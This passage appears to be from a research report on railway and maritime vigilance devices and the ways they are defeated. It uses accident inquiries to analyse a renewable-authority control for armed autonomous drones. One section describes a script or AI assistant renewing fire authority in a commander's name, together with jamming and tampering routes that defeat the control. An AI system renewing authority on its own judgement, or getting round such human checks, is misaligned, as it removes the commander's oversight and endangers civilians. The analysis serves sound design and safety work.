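The National Transportation Safety Board was more hopeful about alerters in its investigation of the 2005 collision at Anding. The train that ran the red signal had no alerter, and its crew had been sleeping only about five and a half hours a night. An alerter would have gone off four or five times on the approach, and the board thought it unlikely that the driver could have reset it that often by reflex "without any increase in his awareness". If he had not responded, the device would have stopped the train.

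The board distinguished Anding from Sugar Valley, where the train had already slowed and entered a siding. At that lower speed, a sleepy driver had fewer alarms to answer. The board still concluded only that an alerter "may have prevented" the Anding collision. It had been more confident about a 1988 collision in Pennsylvania, stating that a state-of-the-art device would have stopped the train.

The strength of the board's argument depends on how likely a drowsy driver is to answer any one alarm. If that probability is p, and each alarm is independent of the last, the probability that he answers all of n alarms is:

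P = pⁿ

If p is one half, the chance P that the driver answers all five alarms is about 3%, and the device almost certainly stops the train. If p is 0.95, P is 77%. For the Marburg train drivers, p must have been close to the higher value, since nine of the 12 reached light sleep and none of them missed a deadline for braking. But alarms are not really independent, and the board suggested that each one leaves the driver a little more awake than the one before. The EEG recordings count against this, at least for the SIFA, because the arousal often faded within seconds.

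The two devices make different demands, though. The SIFA lets a driver set his own rhythm, whereas at 45 mph, the average speed at Anding, an alerter would wait 53 seconds before alerting an idle driver, which would make it harder for him to answer in a half-sleeping rhythm. The Middleton device, with its 50-second cycle, alerted its driver about as often as the board imagined for Anding. He was aware enough to notice a yellow signal between alerts, as the board would have predicted, but he did not stay awake for the 20 seconds after he answered the last one.

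Figures from everyday service show that tired drivers respond less well. The New Zealand commission cites a German study of a device that sounded a hooter when a driver failed to respond to a warning light. The hooter was most likely to sound at around three in the morning and in the early afternoon, when the body clock makes people sleepiest. The early-morning peak was much sharper among drivers in the fourth to sixth hour of a shift than in the first three hours. Since Peter and colleagues report that forced stops were extremely rare, German drivers evidently answered the hooter nearly every time. Their late responses were therefore evidence of fatigue, but had no effect on the emergency brake, which acted only when a driver did not respond at all.

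The strongest sign that fatigue can defeat a driver's habit comes from *Simulated train driving* (Dorrian, Roach and colleagues, 2007). The study tested 20 train drivers in a rail simulator at low, moderate and high levels of fatigue, and penalty brakings increased as the drivers grew more tired. Unlike the Marburg volunteers, these drivers had a train to run, so the failure of some to respond to the device limits the claim that experienced drivers can keep responding while half asleep.

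As fatigue rose, the same drivers more often exceeded the speed limit by over 25%. At high fatigue, they more often failed to act but took fewer wrong actions. Fuel use and braking errors were worst at moderate fatigue, when the drivers were still using the controls a good deal. Dorrian and colleagues interpret this pattern as disengagement, meaning that a very tired driver largely stops interacting with the train. If the driver fails to renew, the train stops, which is relatively safe, but a vigilance device cannot detect a dangerous failure to brake for a curve as long as the driver keeps renewing. The drivers were at best moderately aware of their own decline, so a railway could not count on them to report it.

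An officer overseeing autonomous drones has less to do than these drivers, so her disengagement would cause less visible trouble. If she disengaged enough to stop renewing, the drones' authority would lapse. The greater danger comes earlier, when she is still alert enough to press the button but has stopped following events on the road.

### Quick responses

People who hear the same alarm all day may stop heeding it, which psychologists call habituation. Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, looked for it in American drivers and did not find it. Nine experienced drivers each spent four to six hours in a full-size simulator, where the alerter showed a silent countdown for five seconds and then sounded an alarm. The eight drivers included in the analysis pressed the reset button 288 times, on average 3.66 seconds after the countdown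 began, before the alarm was due, and no penalty brake followed.

The test for habituation used unfamiliar tones, which the drivers had to acknowledge with a different button. If someone has grown used to a sound, hearing a new one should restore their response to the old one. A habituated driver would therefore answer the alerter more slowly just before a tone than just after it. The drivers averaged 3.52 seconds before the tones and 3.75 seconds after them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

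A small pilot study can easily miss a real effect. Ozdemir and colleagues believed that most of the drivers were extra attentive because the route was unfamiliar and strangers were watching. The experimenter's computer also made up to 13 other noises in a session, and the drivers mistook some of them for test tones, so they may not have had time to get used to the alerter between sounds. The researchers recommended repeating the work on real locomotives.

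The larger difficulty is that the study measured how fast the drivers pressed, and people can press very fast out of habit. An officer who renews from habit would probably answer within a few seconds every time. To distinguish her from an attentive officer, an experimenter would have to stop the exercise after a press and ask what had changed on the road. The same drivers never let the alerter run out, but they acknowledged only 59 of the 68 unfamiliar tones, or 87%. The comparison is rough, because each tone sounded once and ignoring it had no consequences. Still, it suggests that a driver who answers the alerter promptly may not respond to everything else that matters.

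Drivers can also press the button by reflex when they aren't sleepy. Ozdemir and colleagues describe Italian research from 2004 on drivers who had to acknowledge warnings in the cab. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button to silence warnings as soon as they sounded, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning. One driver missed a stop signal despite a warning that he had to acknowledge. The researchers thought the system had encouraged the reflex because its warnings were usually uninformative and inaccurate. Prompts throughout a quiet night to renew authority to fire could encourage the same reflex.

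Some researchers have tried to design alerters that require thought to answer. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* reports less eye closure at night with a simple mental task than with an ordinary alerter. Others want to observe the driver directly. In July 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration published a trial of this approach by Dunn, Miller and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*. Nine passenger-train drivers operated a simulator while a camera tracked their faces and eyes, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

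Both systems showed some promise at detecting fatigue, but neither produced data reliable enough for continuous use. The glasses were uncomfortable and slipped, and one pair failed to detect a driver's pupils for five minutes. The camera stopped tracking drivers' faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they tired. Dunn and colleagues suggest that several cameras could solve this but would cost more. An officer at a console moves less than a driver in a cab, so a camera might follow her eyes more easily. It could show that she was awake and facing the screen, but not whether she had decided that the drones should keep their authority to fire.

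## How do operators and automation defeat these devices?

A driver who renews while half asleep still makes the movement himself. Operators have also made the movement unnecessary, sometimes unintentionally. The weight of a leg or a wedged stick can hold down a pedal, an automatic horn can reset a timer, and a crew can leave the device switched off. The machine then keeps running whether or not the operator is fit to control it.

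### The weight of a leg

On 31 January 2003 a four-car passenger train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, and its driver probably collapsed soon afterwards with full power applied. The train sped up for more than a minute and entered a curve at about 117 km/h. The speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h, and a train would overturn at about 110 km/h. The crash killed the driver and six of the 47 passengers. A special commission of inquiry found that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest, according to a summary on Research Data Australia.

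The train, a Tangara, had a dead-man's pedal that worked much like the three-position switch on a robot's control unit. The driver kept the pedal in a central position with his feet, and too little or too much pressure cut the power and applied the brakes. (He could instead twist and hold a handle on the power controller.) The pedal should therefore have stopped the train if his foot slipped off or his body slumped forward, but a heavy man's resting legs pressed with a force between the two limits.

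The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* measured the force needed to operate the pedal on the wrecked train and on five others. A driver had to push with 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, to set the pedal. The brakes then stayed off until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of four to five and a half kilograms. The railway had never specified a minimum for this second force. A driver could therefore set the pedal with a deliberate push and then hold it with a leg too light to have set it.

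The driver had weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators had three police officers of his height and weight feign collapse in a simulator. They found that a person heavier than 110 kg, with both feet well forward, held the pedal in position by the weight of his legs alone. Someone of the driver's build could also hold it there with one foot and his legs crossed, or with a knee or shoe caught on the cab fittings.

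The pedal from the wrecked train worked correctly when investigators tested it. Routine checks could hardly have revealed the problem, because at the inspection every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until a light came on, which showed only that a living person could set it. An army would miss a similar problem if it tested its drones only by letting one interval expire on the ground. That test would show that authority lapses when no renewal arrives, but not whether renewals would keep arriving after the officer had died.

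### Fourteen years of warnings

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem with the pedal since 1988, the year the Tangara entered service. That November, one of its instructors wrote that when his feet were well forward on the pedal, the weight of his legs kept it set, and that jamming his feet under the cab heater had the same effect. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, but conceded in 1991 that the legs of a driver weighing more than 115 kg could in theory keep the pedal set.

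Between 1992 and 1996, at least three reports by consultants and experts called the device inadequate and urged the railway to add a vigilance device, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a political news outlet. One expert, Anderson, testified that he had warned of the danger in 1994 and again in 1999. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported that a rail steering committee dismissed his proposal because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. After the accident, investigators repeated some of their simulator tests in the unused cab of a moving Tangara and got matching results, which is strong evidence against the committee's argument.

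Other trains in New South Wales already had vigilance devices, including all the locomotives and the newer long-distance trains. One of these devices would probably have saved the Waterfall train, though with little time to spare, because the train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. A report for the special commission concluded that the device on the state's double-deck intercity trains, which reacts faster at higher speeds, would have braked the train enough to keep it upright. A slower device might not have acted in time. The one on the coal train at Beresfield had a 94-second cycle, which would have been too long if the Waterfall driver had reset it as he applied full power.

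The railway also relied on the guard, who rode at the other end of the train and could apply the emergency brake. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place. At least 37% of trains exceeded the speed limit on that stretch during January, so a fast run may not have seemed unusual to him. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train or decide when to intervene, and that the higher standing of drivers discouraged some guards from challenging them. A junior officer who could cancel a commander's renewal would face a greater difference in rank.

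Five days after the accident, another driver reported that he could override the pedal by wedging his foot under the heater. In documenting his report, the railway appeared to assume that nobody there had known of the trick, although the instructor had described it in 1988. The warnings had gone to various people over 14 years, and the railway had no single hazard register in which someone had to assess them and record a decision.

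### Flags and brake shoes

Some Tangara drivers defeated the pedal on purpose. Drivers told the investigators, directly or by implication, that colleagues wedged one of the cab's red signal flags between the desk and the pedal. Marks under the desk in the wrecked train's rear car matched a flag handle. The investigators then examined a random sample of 29 Tangara cars and found similar marks in every one. In eight of them, somebody had stuck a gum-like substance in the foot well, apparently to stop the flag from slipping. Witnesses also described elastic bands and weights, such as bags, on the twist handle.

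There were stories that maintenance staff used flags in the same way, so they may have made some of the marks, but the investigators took the extent of the marks and the gum as evidence that drivers were responsible. The marks show that the practice had spread through the fleet, but not how many drivers did it or how often, since one driver could have marked many cabs over the years. Nothing suggested that the driver who died at Waterfall had ever done it. Drivers' attitudes varied, and one told the inquiry he had refused to take out a train whose dead-man's brake had failed.

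Discomfort is the most likely motive. Drivers had complained that using the controls caused injuries resembling repetitive strain, much as German drivers blamed the SIFA pedal for back and leg pain. The railway responded by changing the direction the handle twisted. A driver who wedges the pedal because his leg hurts may intend to stay alert, and on almost every journey he will. He is more comfortable every day, and he may go his whole career without needing the protection he has given up.

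Canadian drivers also found it tiring to hold a pedal down for hours, and some weighted it with a worn-out brake shoe, a heavy block of iron. The practice drew attention after 8 February 1986, when a freight train ran past signals near Hinton, Alberta, and struck a passenger train, killing 23 people. Nobody applied the brakes on either train. The collision destroyed the freight train's leading cab, so the inquiry could not tell whether the driver had put a weight on his pedal.

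Foisy (1986), in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision*, concluded that the pedal would have stopped the train if it had been working properly and the driver's foot had come off it in time. Staff had tested the pedal before departure and found it working. Possible explanations include a weight on the pedal, a driver who fell asleep or collapsed with a foot still on it, and a driver who was awake but inattentive. Hinton is therefore good evidence that a dead-man's pedal can fail to protect a train, but weaker evidence of a crash caused by tampering.

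The second locomotive had a more modern vigilance device that was harder to tamper with, but the driver was in the first locomotive, and the railway had no policy of putting the better-equipped one in front. The conductor at the back of the train could have applied the emergency brake, and the rules required him to do so if he could not reach the driver by radio. By his own account, he had more than three minutes after his first call went unanswered, but like the second person at Waterfall, he did not act.

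Foisy also came across a list that workers in the Edmonton yard had to sign as they finished each task in preparing the locomotives. The crew was busy that night, so the supervisor filled in the list for them, assuming they had done what the routine required. They probably had, but Foisy decided that the list added nothing to the workers' own testimony because the supervisor had not done the work. A renewal log would be equally weak evidence if staff filled it in for a busy commander.

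### The horn at Hoxie

At 2:28 in the morning on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train hit a northbound one head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas. The southbound train had passed three consecutive signals requiring it to slow down and then stop. Its driver and conductor died, and the two men on the other train suffered serious injuries.

American trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one before a public road crossing. Many locomotives have a horn sequencer that, once the driver switches it on, repeats this pattern until he switches it off. Using the horn is one of the actions that reset the alerter. But on a series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives, all more than 20 years old, the factory had wired the sequencer so that every blast reset the alerter, including the automatic ones.

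The driver switched on the sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the collision, and it ran for about four minutes. If each pattern took 20 seconds, that single press produced about 50 resets. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016), the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the devices had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

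The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report* found that both men had fallen asleep. It attributed this to the driver's inadequately treated sleep apnea, the conductor's irregular hours and the time of night. It listed the sequencer as a contributing factor because the device had "negated the operation" of the alerter. According to the Associated Press's *NTSB: Crew fatigue main reason behind fatal 2014 train crash*, investigators found that a properly working alerter would have warned the crew at least three times.

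The Federal Railroad Administration was more cautious in its safety advisory *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), issued a year before the board settled on a cause. It noted that somebody had switched off the horn 44 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph the alerter waited 53 seconds before its first warning, so no alarm was possible in that final stretch. The agency concluded that the alerter would probably not have reached the end of its cycle before the collision, whether or not the horn had been resetting it.

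That conclusion holds only for the last 44 seconds. According to the same advisory, the train's recorded speed allowed two intervals while the horn was running in which the alerter could have sounded and then stopped the train. The board counted at least three warnings. At a steady 45 mph, four minutes would contain four full intervals, and the driver's one throttle change in that time could have removed only one, leaving three. But the train had been accelerating, and an alerter waits longer at lower speeds, so two is also plausible.

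Even one interval might have been enough to stop the train. The alerter flashed a light for ten seconds, added an alarm of rising volume for another ten, and then applied the brakes. If the interval had been 53 seconds and nobody had touched the controls after starting the horn, braking would have begun 73 seconds later. The collision would still have been three minutes and 40 seconds away, ample time to stop a freight train from 45 mph. The throttle change would have delayed braking, but the regulator's count of two intervals allows for the speed and still leaves two chances to stop the train.

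It is less certain that the crew would have let the alarm run out. To explain how a sleeping man could have turned off the horn, the board's medical officer compared it to hitting the snooze button on an alarm clock. He might have silenced an alerter in the same way. The Federal Railroad Administration could not rule out that the driver had been pressing the reset button all along, because the collision had destroyed the leading locomotive's event recorder. But he would have had to respond by reflex two or three times to an alarm that grew louder. Without the sequencer, therefore, the crew would probably have had a good chance of being saved. The board was surer about positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if its driver does not obey a signal. It said this system would have prevented the accident.

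The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* disagrees with the board more sharply. It found that fatigue was "not probable" as a contributing factor and reported no issues with the locomotives. The fatigue finding came from a computer model that uses default settings for employees who supply no information about their sleep, and neither man survived to supply any. The board's account is more convincing because it had medical evidence about the driver's apnea. The report's finding on equipment is also hard to reconcile with the advisory, which describes the faulty wiring in detail.

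Union Pacific modified its locomotives. The regulator asked every freight railway to check for similar circuits and explained how the alerter rule applies to horns. The rule allows a reset when the driver moves the horn handle, so the first blast of a sequence counts as a reset but the automatic ones after it do not. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01, Enforcement Guidance for requiring a manual reset*, which lists an effective date of August 2025, has since given the regulator's inspectors guidance on enforcing this point.

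Nobody at Hoxie set out to defeat the alerter. The sequencer spared drivers a repetitive task, and the wiring followed a sensible rule about what an awake driver does. The fault went unnoticed for some 20 years because an alerter that resets too often does not disrupt normal running. If it had stopped trains for no reason, crews would have complained within days.

### Watch alarms at sea

Ships have a vigilance device with an interval close to the ten minutes in the drone example. International performance standards, adopted in 2002, let a bridge watch alarm stay silent for 3 to 12 minutes. A light then comes on, and an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. If the officer on watch still does not respond, a second alarm sounds after another 15 seconds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. The device calls another person and never stops the ship, so a false alarm is less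 disruptive than a false stop on a railway, though it may wake and annoy the person called.

Crews still leave the watch alarm off. In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off the Farne Islands, in north-east England, after the officer on watch fell asleep with the alarm switched off. In February 2015 the *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer, who was alone on the bridge, had been drinking and that the watch alarm was off. The radar had its own alarm, which sounded every six minutes, but he could reset it from his chair.

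The standards partly address this by letting only the captain switch the alarm off. That stops a junior officer from disabling it in order to doze, but it doesn't stop a captain from switching it off because he finds it a nuisance, or from never turning it on. A military commander would be in the captain's position. He would probably have the authority to suspend the renewal requirement meant to restrain him.

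### Machine guards and steering wheels

Accident reports cannot show how common tampering is, but factory surveys give a better idea. A 2006 study of metalworking firms, published by the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. Most of these were interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens a guard but do not require the operator to keep renewing permission to run. The figure comes from estimates by people in the industry, not from a count by inspectors. Still, it suggests that bypassing safety devices can be routine at work.

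The workers' reasons were mostly practical. The guards slowed the work or blocked the view of the part, and workers could not set up some machines or clear jams with the guards in place. False stops give people a similar motive to bypass a device. The international standard on interlocks, revised in 2013, now calls for designers to identify what would tempt someone to bypass the device and to remove that temptation where they can. A designer of renewable authority could likewise consider whether an officer would be tempted to bypass the device if renewal meant looking away from a developing attack to press a button.

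Some car owners have gone further and bought products made to defeat such checks. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, senses the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel and warns the driver if it detects none. Some owners hung weights on the wheel to supply that force. One American company sold a weight called the Autopilot Buddy until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered it to stop in June 2018, but any object of about the right weight could do the same job. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks, after the regulator had concluded that they might not be enough to prevent misuse.

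The steering wheel and the Tangara pedal were both easy to defeat because they accepted a steady force from any source. A flagstick or a hanging weight cannot satisfy a vigilance device, but a machine that moves or sends a signal can, as the horn did at Hoxie.

### Renewal on the commander's behalf

Each kind of defeat could occur in an armed force. If a control station accepted steady pressure on a button, a dead officer's hand could keep the drones armed. A tired operator might tape the button down to free his hands. A commander who feared a lapse during an attack might order the mechanism turned off beforehand, and a contractor might sell his unit a device that pressed the button for them. The most likely defeat, though, is a version of the Hoxie horn, in which a staff officer's script or an AI assistant sends the renewals in the commander's name.

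An officer responsible for six groups of drones, each with a ten-minute interval, would have to renew once every 100 seconds on average, so she would be tempted to automate the task. Somebody on her staff could write a short program in an afternoon to send all six renewals on time. The program would prevent accidental lapses, and for weeks it might seem to be a clear improvement. Like the wiring at Hoxie, it would cause no false stops that might lead someone to investigate.

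If a shell then killed the officer, the drones would keep their authority past the ten-minute renewal interval, until the program failed, the link broke or someone found the program and shut it down. The mechanism would still protect against a lost link, because jamming would block the program's messages and the drones would hold fire. But it would be an ordinary computer lease, with no human involved. Encryption would not help, since it could show that a renewal came from the officer's terminal but not that she had sent it.

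An AI assistant is harder to dismiss than a script, because it could examine the situation before each renewal. It might watch the video from the road, renew if nothing had changed, and alert the officer if it saw refugees or friendly troops. Because it would not get bored, it might well check the road more reliably on a long, quiet night than an officer who has already pressed the button 40 times.

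But the drones could then continue if the officer stayed silent. She would have to notice a problem that the assistant had missed and stop them, as with a kill switch. The assistant might also make the same mistakes as the drones. If the drones' software mistook a bus for a military truck, an assistant trained on similar images could do so too and renew their authority to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann's condition that a commander should not rely on the machine's own assessment would rule this out, at least if the assistant counts as part of the machine.

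The American reading of the alerter rule suggests that an officer who tells her assistant to keep renewing until dawn has acted only once, like the driver who switched on the horn. Her instruction should therefore count as one renewal and expire after ten minutes. The drones could not enforce this by themselves, because they could not distinguish an automatic renewal from one she had sent by hand. At Hoxie, investigators found the fault by testing another locomotive of the same series. An army would have to inspect the software at its control stations just as closely, before an accident happened.

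## What do false stops cost, and how do they change the device?

A false stop occurs when the device acts although the operator was fit and wanted to continue. False stops are much harder to overlook than the wiring fault at Hoxie, and they give staff a reason to want the device slower, easier to satisfy or switched off. Railways have kept them rare, mostly by making renewal easy. An army would find it harder to keep them rare because its renewals would travel by radio, and a radio link can fail while the officer is alert.

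### Stops that catch busy drivers

The few SIFA emergency brakings happened mostly during slow running and shunting. Drivers told Peter and colleagues that this was because the device was harder to attend to then. A driver who is shunting changes direction often and has to watch the wagons and the staff on the ground, so he can easily lose track of the seconds. If the drivers were right, most of these stops happened when they were busy rather than asleep. Their account may be a little self-serving, since being busy is easier to excuse than dozing, but it fits the Marburg recordings, in which people close to sleep still operated the device in time to prevent braking.

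Horn warnings were also infrequent, according to a 1972 report on a very large sample of drivers that Peter and colleagues cite. But false stops can still shape drivers' opinions of a device more than true stops do, because collapses are even rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver collapses once in a million shifts and a fit driver misses the deadline once in 10,000 shifts. The device would then make 100 false stops for every true one, and almost every driver who had been through an emergency braking would remember it as a false stop.

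An officer would also be most likely to miss a renewal when she was busiest, perhaps because another group of drones needed her attention. On a train this kind of stop is plainly a mistake, since the driver is occupied with driving. For the officer, a lapse is arguably the right result, because if she has no time to look at the road, nobody is judging whether the drones there should keep their authority to fire. Her commander would probably still call it a fault if a column of tanks got through.

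### Prompts and alarms

Prompts are far more common than stops. Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System*, put 16 American drivers in a full-size simulator for runs of about 90 minutes over a route they knew. On average, the alerter prompted rested drivers 14.7 times a run, and drivers who had already spent at least four hours at work or in the simulator 17.4 times. At those rates, a driver would get a prompt every five or six minutes, or 79 to 93 in an eight-hour shift. The drivers usually answered within a few seconds, and the longest warning lasted ten seconds.

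A German driver who releases the SIFA pedal every 15 seconds renews more than 20 times as often as the American drivers did. The American figure is lower partly because using the controls also reset the alerter. The alerter's prompts seem to have done little harm to train handling. The drivers averaged 79.8 out of 100 with the alerter and 80.5 without it. Of the 14 who commented on it, 11 liked it and two were indifferent. The other thought it would be useless to a driver who did not care enough to stay awake, and "merely a nuisance" to one who did.

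It is harder to find out how often alerters stop fit drivers in ordinary service. The simulator study by Ozdemir and colleagues produced about 43 hours of video of nine drivers, too little to measure a rare event. With 80 prompts in a shift, a driver who missed even 1% of them would have a false stop on most shifts. Drivers would not tolerate that for long, so the real miss rate must be much lower.

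The alerter also competes with other alarms in the cab. Ozdemir and colleagues report that many drivers complain of too many audible warnings and of the work of answering them. They cite 1995 research finding that people are likely to ignore alarms that are often false, especially when busy. *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021), a study for the Canadian transport ministry, reports concern that successive upgrades had left drivers with a "confusing array of controls and displays". An officer with six groups of drones could face the same problem if each group had its own renewal prompt as well as warnings about fuel, weather and lost links.

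### How railways lightened the burden

Designers have mainly responded by counting more kinds of activity as a renewal. Rohter and Jacobius explain that they did so because a dead-man's pedal keeps the driver in one position and a reset button gives him an extra task. An alerter called the Vapor Plus-One avoided both problems by resetting at any touch, but a driver could defeat it by rigging an electrical short to his seat. The design they tested instead reset when he moved the controls, as modern alerters do. At Hoxie, the horn later reset an alerter in the same way and kept it quiet. These changes spared fit drivers some work but made a reset weaker evidence that anyone had meant to give it.

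A drone control station could do the same by counting any use of the equipment, such as turning a camera, as a renewal. The officer would get fewer prompts and cause fewer false lapses. But she might turn the camera because something on the road worried her, and that would give the drones another ten minutes of authority while she was still making up her mind.

In 2012 the American railway industry asked for shorter intervals between alerter prompts. As first published, the federal rule applied its formula at every speed, so at 10 mph an alerter would have gone four minutes between prompts. The Association of American Railroads, whose own standard set a maximum of about two minutes, argued that more frequent alerts would improve safety and asked for permission to prompt drivers more often than the formula specified, at all speeds. The Federal Railroad Administration agreed only for speeds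 below 20 mph, which is why the rule sets a fixed range of intervals there.

The regulator cited a rear-end collision at about 23 mph that killed two people at Red Oak, Iowa, in April 2011. The collision happened about seven seconds before the alerter was due to act, and the regulator conceded that neither timing would have saved the victims. The case is weak support for a shorter interval, since an alarm seven seconds earlier would have sounded at about the moment of impact.

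The petition is good evidence that false stops do not always lead to pressure for longer intervals. But the companies had an interest in protecting their existing standard, and drivers rather than managers would have to answer the extra prompts. A military commander would himself lose firepower in a false lapse, so he would be more likely to ask for a longer interval.

Railways also allow staff to switch off a troublesome device. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes the British practice, in which a driver may isolate the vigilance device if he cannot reset its warning. If the device fails during a journey, he may isolate it only when a trained guard or second driver is there to apply the emergency brake. Without a way to isolate the device, one faulty timer could block a main line for hours.

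People also switch devices off without such a reason. Mok cites two coal-train drivers in Australia's Hunter Valley who disabled theirs in August 2013 and read a newspaper while driving. The Federal Railroad Administration has penalized railways many times for running locomotives whose alerters did not work. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many of those alerters had failed and how many someone had disabled out of annoyance, so the penalties are poor evidence about false stops.

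Mok considers the British device far too slow, because it can take 65 seconds to react, and a train at 125 mph covers 3.6 kilometres in that time. She proposes monitoring the driver closely enough to detect sleep within two seconds. But checking more often creates more chances for false alarms. An eight-hour shift contains 14,400 two-second periods, so a detector that misjudged one in 10,000 would raise a false alarm more than once a shift on average. With the same error rate, a device that checked every 65 seconds would raise one about every 23 shifts.

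Ahmadi Rad and colleagues would have the brakes respond to an unsafe situation rather than to a missed acknowledgement. Positive train control works this way, and it would not stop a train on a clear line because the driver was too busy to respond. The idea suits trains because a computer can compare a train's speed with the limit and its position with the next red signal. For the same approach to work on a drone, the drone would have to recognise by itself that the vehicle ahead was a bus full of civilians. Renewable authority is meant for situations in which an army cannot rely on the drone to do that.

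### Missed pulses

Railways already use a radio heartbeat. In some American yards, an operator on the ground drives a locomotive with a control unit he wears on a harness. The federal rule, as published by FindLaw, requires separate checks on the link and the operator. If the signal fails for a set period of at most five seconds, the locomotive must cut its power and apply its brakes. The operator must also reset an alertness device by hand at least every 60 seconds, or the locomotive stops in the same way.

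These limits are strict, but the controls hold the locomotive to 15 mph, so it travels only about 34 metres in five seconds, and a false stop in a yard does little harm. Drones thirty kilometres away would lose contact more often, and a false lapse in their authority to fire could do much more.

Suppose that a control station sends each drone a pulse every 60 seconds, that one pulse in 20 fails to arrive, and that each failure is independent of the others. The drone's authority lapses after n misses in a row. The expected number of false lapses per drone per day is:

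F = 1440 × 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ

A day has 1,440 minutes. A run of misses can begin only after a pulse that arrived. The probability that a pulse arrives is 0.95, and the probability that the next n pulses all fail is 0.05ⁿ. Counting only the start of each run avoids counting one long gap as several lapses.

Allowing more missed pulses also leaves the drone armed for longer after the pulses stop. The table assumes that they stop as soon as the officer stops renewing. If she renews only every ten minutes and the station sends the pulses in between, the drone also stays armed for whatever remains of her ten minutes.

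| Misses in a row before a lapse | Longest residual authority | False lapses per drone per day | False lapses per day among 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 68 | 13,680 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 3.4 | 684 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 0.17 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 0.009 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 0.0004 | 0.09 |

Requiring one more miss before authority lapses adds a minute of residual authority and cuts false lapses to a twentieth. If authority lapses after three misses, a single drone lapses by mistake about once every six days, but a force of 200 has 34 false lapses a day, or one every 42 minutes. If it lapses after four, the same force has a false lapse about every 14 hours.

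False stops directly take away very little firepower. If an officer restores each drone within a minute, 34 lapses a day take up at most 34 of the 288,000 minutes that 200 drones spend in the air. Her attention is scarcer, and she would have to stop what she was doing 34 times a day to restore authority that should never have lapsed. She would soon learn that a lapse almost always meant a bad link. She might then restore authority as automatically as an experienced driver silences a buzzer, even when the pulses had stopped for a good reason.

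Engineers could reduce false lapses without allowing more misses by sending each pulse several times. If the station sent three copies a few seconds apart, all three would fail only once in 8,000 pulses. A drone that lapsed after a single missed pulse would then lapse by mistake 0.18 times a day, about as often as one that allowed three misses, but with one minute of residual authority instead of three. The copies help only if they fail independently, though, and a hill that blocks the first copy will probably block the third too.

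### When the losses come together

Radio losses often come in clusters. A drone that flies behind a ridge loses every pulse until it comes out again. Suppose that the link still loses one pulse in 20 overall, but in gaps that last five minutes on average. After one miss, the next pulse then fails with a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.05. Each drone has 14.4 gaps a day, and the number that last long enough to cause a lapse is:

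F = 14.4 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

With three misses allowed, each drone now lapses falsely 9.2 times a day instead of 0.17, and the force of 200 has about 1,840 false lapses a day instead of 34. Allowing a fourth miss lowers the rate per drone only to 7.4. To get back to 0.17, the designer would have to allow 21 misses, which would leave the drones armed for up to 21 minutes after the officer died. An army that calculated its limit from the average loss rate alone would have far more false lapses in the mountains than it expected.

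Jamming is worse, because the enemy chooses when it happens. If three missed pulses end the authority, an enemy who blocks the link for a little over three minutes can disarm all 200 drones at once, just before his vehicles reach the road. Allowing a fourth miss would only force him to jam for one more minute. Transmitting for longer risks revealing his position, but he may not care if he has already moved his column through.

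The effect can also outlast the jamming. If an officer needs ten seconds to check and restore each drone, 200 drones will take her about 33 minutes. She could restore them all with one press, but she would be renewing authority to fire in 200 places without looking at most of them.

Railways accepted a similar weakness when they adopted the air brake. A burst hose applies the brake (Federal Register, 1997), so anyone with a knife can stop a parked train from leaving. But few people want to, and a railway can inspect the hose and send the train on its way. An enemy, by contrast, has good reason to keep jamming for as long as it works.

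Oktenli points out that a disarmed drone can still track targets. Even so, the enemy has an incentive to make the drone's authority to fire lapse. Commanders who lost an engagement because of such a lapse would want the device changed.

### What commanders would ask for

The simplest way to reduce false stops is to lengthen the interval between renewals. If it were an hour, most interruptions from terrain or brief jamming would not stop the drones. But jamming also prevents the officer from sending an order to stop. If refugees reached the road one minute after she renewed and the link then failed, the drones could go on attacking for 59 minutes. Railways offer limited precedent for this change. UIC lets railways agree on longer intervals among themselves, and the British device waits about twice as long as the German one, but neither fact shows that false stops were the reason.

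Commanders might also ask to renew in advance. An officer who knew that her drones would spend 20 minutes behind a ridge could grant them 30 minutes of authority before they went in. This is more defensible than a longer interval for everyone, because she would be deciding about a particular gap and could first check what lay beyond the ridge. But by the end of that period, the drones would be acting on a judgement half an hour old. If officers could store up renewals freely, they might grant six at the start of a shift to avoid renewing every ten minutes, and the ten-minute interval would become an hour in practice.

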